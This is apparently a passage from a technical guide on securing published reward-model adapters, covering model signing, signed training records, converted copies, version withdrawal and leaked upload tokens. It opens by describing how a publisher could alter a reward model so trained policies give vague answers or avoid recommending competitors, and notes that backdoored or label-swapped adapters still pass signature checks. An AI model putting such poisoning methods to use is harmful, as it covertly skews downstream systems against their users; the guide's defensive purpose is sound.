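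Using the lower score protects only against an altered model that promotes bad answers. If the altered model instead gives the good answer −5, the lower score is also −5, and the optimal policy gives the vague answer more than 99% of the time. Averaging the scores reduces this only to about 97%. A publisher who wanted policies to avoid a subject, or never to recommend a competitor, could alter a model this way. The team would find the alteration by reading the responses where the two models' scores differ greatly in either direction.

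## Signing and documenting a published checkpoint

The team has had to work out examplelab's base model, score head and file history largely by itself, and examplelab could have spared it most of that work by signing and documenting its files. When a publisher signs its files, anyone can check who released them and whether they have changed since. If it also documents how it made them, users can compare their own copies with the documentation.

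### How model signing works

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free signing program called `model-signing`. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, describe it as suitable for models of any format or size. Its signatures follow a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out two months later. For examplelab's adapter, the process has six steps, the first four on examplelab's side:

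1. The program computes a hash of every file in the adapter's folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, always in the same layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. Examplelab signs the manifest with a private key, a secret that only examplelab holds.
4. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, and examplelab uploads that file with the adapter.
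5. The user's copy of the program checks the signature with the matching public key or certificate, and compares the signer with the one the user expects.
6. It hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the results with the manifest.

An edited chat template makes the last step fail just as an edited weights file does, because both are in the manifest. Since each file has its own hash, a user who needs only the safetensors version can check that and skip the rest, according to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). (CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project whose governing board approved the paper in September 2025.)

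A publisher that signs with a long-lived private key has to keep it secret for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces that key with a login through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm someone's identity to another. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. Someone at examplelab logs in, or an automated training job proves its identity, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, such as `release@examplelab.org`. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

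Examplelab can also check the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. The log doesn't guarantee that every user gets the same model, although Google, which helped to develop the program, claims it does. Examplelab could sign two different adapters and send one only to a team it wanted to influence. Both would pass verification. The log would contain an entry for each, but the team would have to find the second entry and work out what it was for.

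### IBM's Granite models

IBM signs models in its Granite family and tells users how to check them. Users first download the complete weights and make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed a file in their copy. They then run the verification command with the signature file, the expected identity (`Granite.Preview@ibm.com`) and the login service that has to have confirmed it, which is IBM's own. For examplelab's adapter, the command would look like this:

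```
model_signing verify ./rm-adapter \
    --signature rm-adapter.sig \
    --identity "release@examplelab.org" \
    --identity_provider "<examplelab's login service>" \
  && python train_policy.py
```

The last line, which IBM's version doesn't have, starts training only if verification succeeds.

How far a signature can be trusted depends on both the signer's identity and the login service that confirmed it. A valid signature from an unknown person proves very little, and a poorly run login service might confirm an address without checking who controls it.

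IBM's command also ignores the `.git` folder and the `.gitattributes` file. This is harmless because they belong to the version-control system and the loading code doesn't read them. Ignoring anything else would be riskier, since someone could change an ignored Python file without causing an error.

The instructions contain two small errors. They refer to version 1.0.1 of the program but install 1.1.1, and they write the identity with capitals in the command but without them in the explanation. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it. A user whose verification fails may therefore blame the software before suspecting tampering, which would help an attacker.

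IBM's users also need to get the expected identity from somewhere other than the folder they are checking. If the address appears only on the model card, an attacker can replace it as easily as a file hash on the same page. NVIDIA's users face a milder form of this problem because they download both the model and the certificate for checking it from the same company service. A copy of the certificate saved earlier would help if someone broke into that service.

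### "It is signed, so it is safe"

This argument is easy to test on the five claims that the team relies on when it loads the adapter.

A signature supports the first claim, about the publisher, only if the team knows which identity to expect. The documentation for *rh model signing*, a separately packaged build of the program, demonstrates signing with `bert-base-uncased`. Google created that model, but anyone who downloads it and follows the demonstration will produce a valid signature in their own name. The uploader of the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter could have signed those files too. Such a signature leads back to a login, which might be a free email account that the attacker has just opened. It therefore may not identify the attacker, although Google argued in 2023 that tampered models would either fail verification or lead back to the attacker.

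The second claim, that the files are the ones the publisher released, has much better support. However, the signature only protects the files from the moment examplelab signs them, so it can't be used to detect a change made between training and signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and verifying after download and again just before loading. The signature also covers only the files in the adapter's folder, so the team needs otherlab's signature or a list of hashes to check the base model's weights.

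A signature does not detect hidden code, because the signing program hashes a pickle file or a malicious script like any other file. CoSAI suggests that organisations combine signature verification with their own rules, such as a ban on pickle files.

Nor does a signature on its own support the stated lineage, since examplelab can sign a false record as easily as a true one.

Signing doesn't establish the last claim, which is about scores. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. An adapter that examplelab trained on swapped labels would pass verification, and so would one with a backdoor. Even an honest publisher with secure machines can mislabel its data, although Google promised in its announcement of version 1.0 that, with trustworthy training infrastructure, "each model user can trust the model".

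Signing makes a publisher easier to hold to account. CoSAI reasons that users who catch a false claim can trust that signer less in future. The risk of losing trust deters a company like IBM or NVIDIA but has almost no effect on someone who can open a new account.

### Signed training records

To support the claim about lineage, examplelab has to sign a statement about how it trained the adapter. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. For examplelab they might be:

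| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Integrity | These files have these hashes |
| Provenance | Examplelab trained these files from this revision of `otherlab/base-8b` on this version of the data |
| Property | The model in these files ranks 74% of the pairs in a named test set correctly |

All three can use the same format, the in-toto statement. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), such a statement has one or more subjects, a type and the claim itself. Each subject is a file identified by its hash, so nobody can attach last year's benchmark result to this year's adapter unnoticed. Another lab can also sign its own test result for the same hash, which would be better evidence than examplelab's test of its own work.

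For provenance, the software industry has a specification called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which sets out how to record the way a program was built. Google proposed in 2023 to treat training as a kind of build and the training data as one of its ingredients. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a training record could include:

- the datasets, with their versions or hashes and the way the developer sampled them
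- the training scripts and their commits
- the library versions and software environment
- the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and random seeds
- the type of processor and its driver version
- the start and end times, a hash of the log and the hashes of the finished files

This list has no separate entry for a base model, and an adapter's record is of little use without that entry. Google had noted three years earlier that SLSA needed more work on how to describe datasets and pretrained models.

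How much the record proves depends on who writes it. If examplelab's own script fills it in, examplelab can enter anything and sign the result. The record is better evidence if the training platform observes the run, writes the record and signs it with a key that the person running the job can't access.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform that works this way. It trains each model in a managed container, where a fixed program captures the details, hashes the files and signs the record. Anyone who could run arbitrary code during training could also falsify the record, so the platform accepts only approved workflows. These currently cover classification and regression in TensorFlow, so a team couldn't use the platform to train an ordinary reward model with TRL. The paper suggests that secure hardware, which isolates a program and signs a statement of what ran, might later allow a wider range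 of code. It describes the current system as a reference architecture, not a production-ready service.

The training platform must also be protected from intruders. In the SolarWinds attack, which CoSAI cites as an example of a leaked signing key, intruders actually changed the company's software during the build, and the company then signed it with its own key. An intruder on examplelab's training platform could get an altered adapter signed in the same way. SLSA therefore calls for controls against tampering on the platform as well as a record of what the platform did.

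Even an accurate record doesn't establish how an adapter will behave, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating a signed SLSA record as proof of safety. For example, a record that names version 2 of a preference dataset doesn't show that the labels are right. But if someone later finds poisoned labels in that version, everyone who uses the adapter can find out from the record that it is affected.

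### Converted copies

A signature covers a file's exact bytes, so it no longer verifies once anyone converts the file. If a colleague lowers an adapter's numerical precision to save memory, verification fails even though the conversion did no harm. Signing the converted copy would show who converted it, but a dishonest colleague could just as easily sign a copy they had tampered with.

The reliable remedy is to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often this is possible for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained usable files. The source weights and other inputs were obtainable in 148 cases. No repository recorded the software environment the publisher had used for the conversion, so by their standard none could be verified from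 its own records.

That doesn't mean the files are suspect. The researchers tried the conversion themselves for four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files they tested. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing recipe for individual layers, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on Arm processors. One compiler setting, which isn't the default, made the output identical across all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

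A 16-bit reward model should be easier to check, because converting 32-bit numbers to 16 bits only rounds them. Examplelab can avoid the need to check conversions by signing and releasing a version at each precision it expects people to use.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, and users verify the files in a separate step. One of NVIDIA's examples is Meta's Llama 3.1, which NVIDIA signs itself just before publication. The signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but whether the weights are the ones Meta trained depends on how NVIDIA obtained them.

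OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) names Kaggle as a second hub with signing, though it also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. The prototype automatically signs each upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, with no extra work for authors. OpenSSF claims that users therefore no longer have to guess whether a model comes from "Meta" or a spoofed account. However, the spoofed account's uploads would also have signatures, so users would still have to notice the wrong name.

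Hugging Face doesn't appear to offer model signing as a hub feature. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists no such feature between 28 May and 30 June, though that is a short period. Publishers can still upload a signature as an ordinary file. The page for *modelvet*, a small tool that looks for these files, calls model signing "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face today". This is a developer's impression, and nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on any public hub.

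When version 1.0 came out, Google and Sigstore described automatic verification in hubs and machine-learning libraries as a plan. There is no sign that Transformers or PEFT has since begun to check signatures when loading a model. For the team in the example, `from_pretrained()` would load a folder even if its signature were broken or missing.

### Signed Git commits

The existing figures are for signed Git commits, which differ from OMS signatures. A developer can sign a commit with a personal key to show who made it. In principle the signature also protects the weights, but it is part of the Git history, so the team won't have it if they download only the files or copy them to a shared folder. An OMS signature is a file that can be copied along with the model.

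*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted signed commits on Hugging Face during 2023, in repositories with at least five commits. Of 2.02 million commits, about 1,240 had a signature, and Hugging Face's site marked only 296 of those as verified. Users couldn't easily check the signatures because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys. The researchers asked for access, but the company's engineers declined.

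An earlier count, in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories. Only two verified organisations had any such repositories. Both counts are old, and the share may have risen since.

Signing is more common elsewhere in software, mainly where a platform requires it or does it automatically. Maven Central, a registry of Java packages, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023, although about a quarter of those signatures failed verification. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33% of the commits in a set of popular repositories. The share was under 10% after excluding commits by bots and changes people made through GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically. If hubs adopt automatic signing as in the Kaggle prototype, the number of signed models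 could rise quickly without publishers taking any more care.

### What examplelab should release

A signature is most useful when the signed folder contains what a user needs to rebuild and test the reward model. For an adapter, that means the following.

| Item | What examplelab releases | What users can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Repository name, commit hash and the hash of every weights file | Load the same base, even from another source |
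| **Adapter** | Safetensors file with the trained score head, and a settings file with the base's revision filled in | Score text without a random head |
| **Tokenizer and chat template** | The files used in training, and the padding token | Give the model text in the form it learned |
| **Preference data** | Name, version or hash, number of pairs, and who or what labelled them | Look up known faults in the data |
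| **Training code** | Commit hash, library versions and settings | See what examplelab did, or repeat it |
| **Random seed** | The number itself | Repeat the run closely, though small hardware differences may remain |
| **Reference scores** | Fixed conversations with their scores and the numerical precision | Test the assembled model |
| **Signature** | One signature over all of these files, with the expected identity on examplelab's own website | Check the publisher and the files |
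| **Status** | Whether the version is current, replaced or withdrawn | Stop using a bad version |

Most of this is easy to record on the day of training but hard to recover a year later. Even if the data is private, examplelab can publish a hash of it so that it can later prove which version it used.

Christian and colleagues provide much of this list for the reward models they trained. They released the checkpoints on Hugging Face along with the training code. In their paper, they name both base models and the preference datasets, and report the LoRA rank (32), $\alpha$ (64), the learning rate, the maximum text length and the batch size (16). A user can quickly compare the rank and $\alpha$ with the adapter's settings file.

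The figures also allow a check on the record itself. The last snapshot of the Skywork run is from step 9,578. With 16 pairs per step and two passes through the data, that makes

$$\frac{9{,}578\times16}{2}=76{,}624$$

pairs, which agrees with the stated size of about 77,000. A dataset of the wrong size, or a run that stopped halfway, would have shown up here.

The paper names each base model without a commit hash, says the seeds were fixed without listing them, and gives no file hashes for the released models. Some of this information may be in the repositories. The paper documents the training in ample detail for research that compares bases, but someone who wants to rebuild one of these reward models in a few years will depend on the base repositories staying unchanged.

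In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) show how small the relevant details can be. They reproduced OpenAI's early work on training models to summarise posts, released their checkpoints, and listed more than 20 implementation details. The instructions in their code repository, *summarize from feedback details*, include the exact settings for preparing the reward model's text. Posts are limited to 512 tokens, and the code can cut a longer post at the last line break before the limit instead of in mid-sentence. Responses are limited to 169 tokens for one dataset and 155 for the other, and the code specifies the padding token. A user who cut every post at exactly 512 tokens would sometimes give the reward model different text from what it was trained on. No hash or signature would reveal the difference, but reference scores for a few long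 posts probably would.

### Withdrawing a version

A signature on a faulty adapter still passes verification after the fault is found. If examplelab discovers in June that it swapped some of the labels for its March adapter, a corrected upload won't reach users who pinned the old commit or copied the files.

Examplelab should publish a withdrawal notice that lists the repository name, the affected commit hashes and file hashes, the date, the fault and the replacement. The file hashes matter because a team with an unlabelled folder has no other way to look up the model. Examplelab should post the notice on its website and at the top of the model card, and sign it with the same identity it used to sign the model. Otherwise, a stranger who gets into the repository could announce a false withdrawal and recommend a malicious replacement.

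If the old files contain malware, the publisher should delete them and keep their hashes in the notice. If the fault is swapped labels, it is better to leave the files in place. Deleting them would make pinned scripts fail with an error, which would at least alert users to the problem, but it would also prevent anyone from comparing the old scores with the new ones.

The notice matters most to teams that have already finished training, because replacing the reward model doesn't correct their policy. An inventory of the policy's files won't list the reward model, so a team can find its affected policies only if it recorded the reward model's hash as an input to each training run. SLSA records can include such inputs.

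### Leaked tokens and deleted accounts

Examplelab uploads its files with an access token, a long password that programs use. Anyone who finds the token can upload in examplelab's name. People leave such credentials in public places, as OpenAI's agents found.

In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced a safer method, announced in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). An automated system such as GitHub's proves its identity to the hub each time it publishes and receives a temporary token. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, a leaked personal token works until its owner revokes it, while a temporary one works for about an hour and for one repository. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, explains that the publisher first has to tell the registry which outside system to trust. Anyone who can change examplelab's automated workflow may then be able to publish through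 it, so examplelab has to guard its code repository as carefully as it once guarded the token.

Shared write access is another weak point for larger groups. The 2023 study of model reuse found that any member with write access to a Hugging Face organisation could change any of its models. Enterprise organisations can now create separate accounts for automated jobs, each with a token limited to what the job needs.

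Signing limits the damage from a stolen upload token if the thief can't also sign. If someone at examplelab signs on another machine with a separate login, the thief can replace the adapter but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement. A hub that signs every upload automatically, as in the Kaggle prototype, would sign the thief's version too.

The last risk comes when examplelab closes. A stranger could register the name if examplelab deleted its account, so it shouldn't delete the account. It can leave the account in place with a note that the project has ended, or transfer the models and keep the old name registered. Signed copies stored elsewhere can still be verified if the original repository disappears.

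The signing identity needs the same care. If examplelab lets `examplelab.org` lapse, whoever buys the domain will receive its email and may be able to sign new files as `release@examplelab.org`, with signatures that pass verification. Before examplelab closes, it can announce the date of its last release so that users know to reject any file the log shows was signed later.
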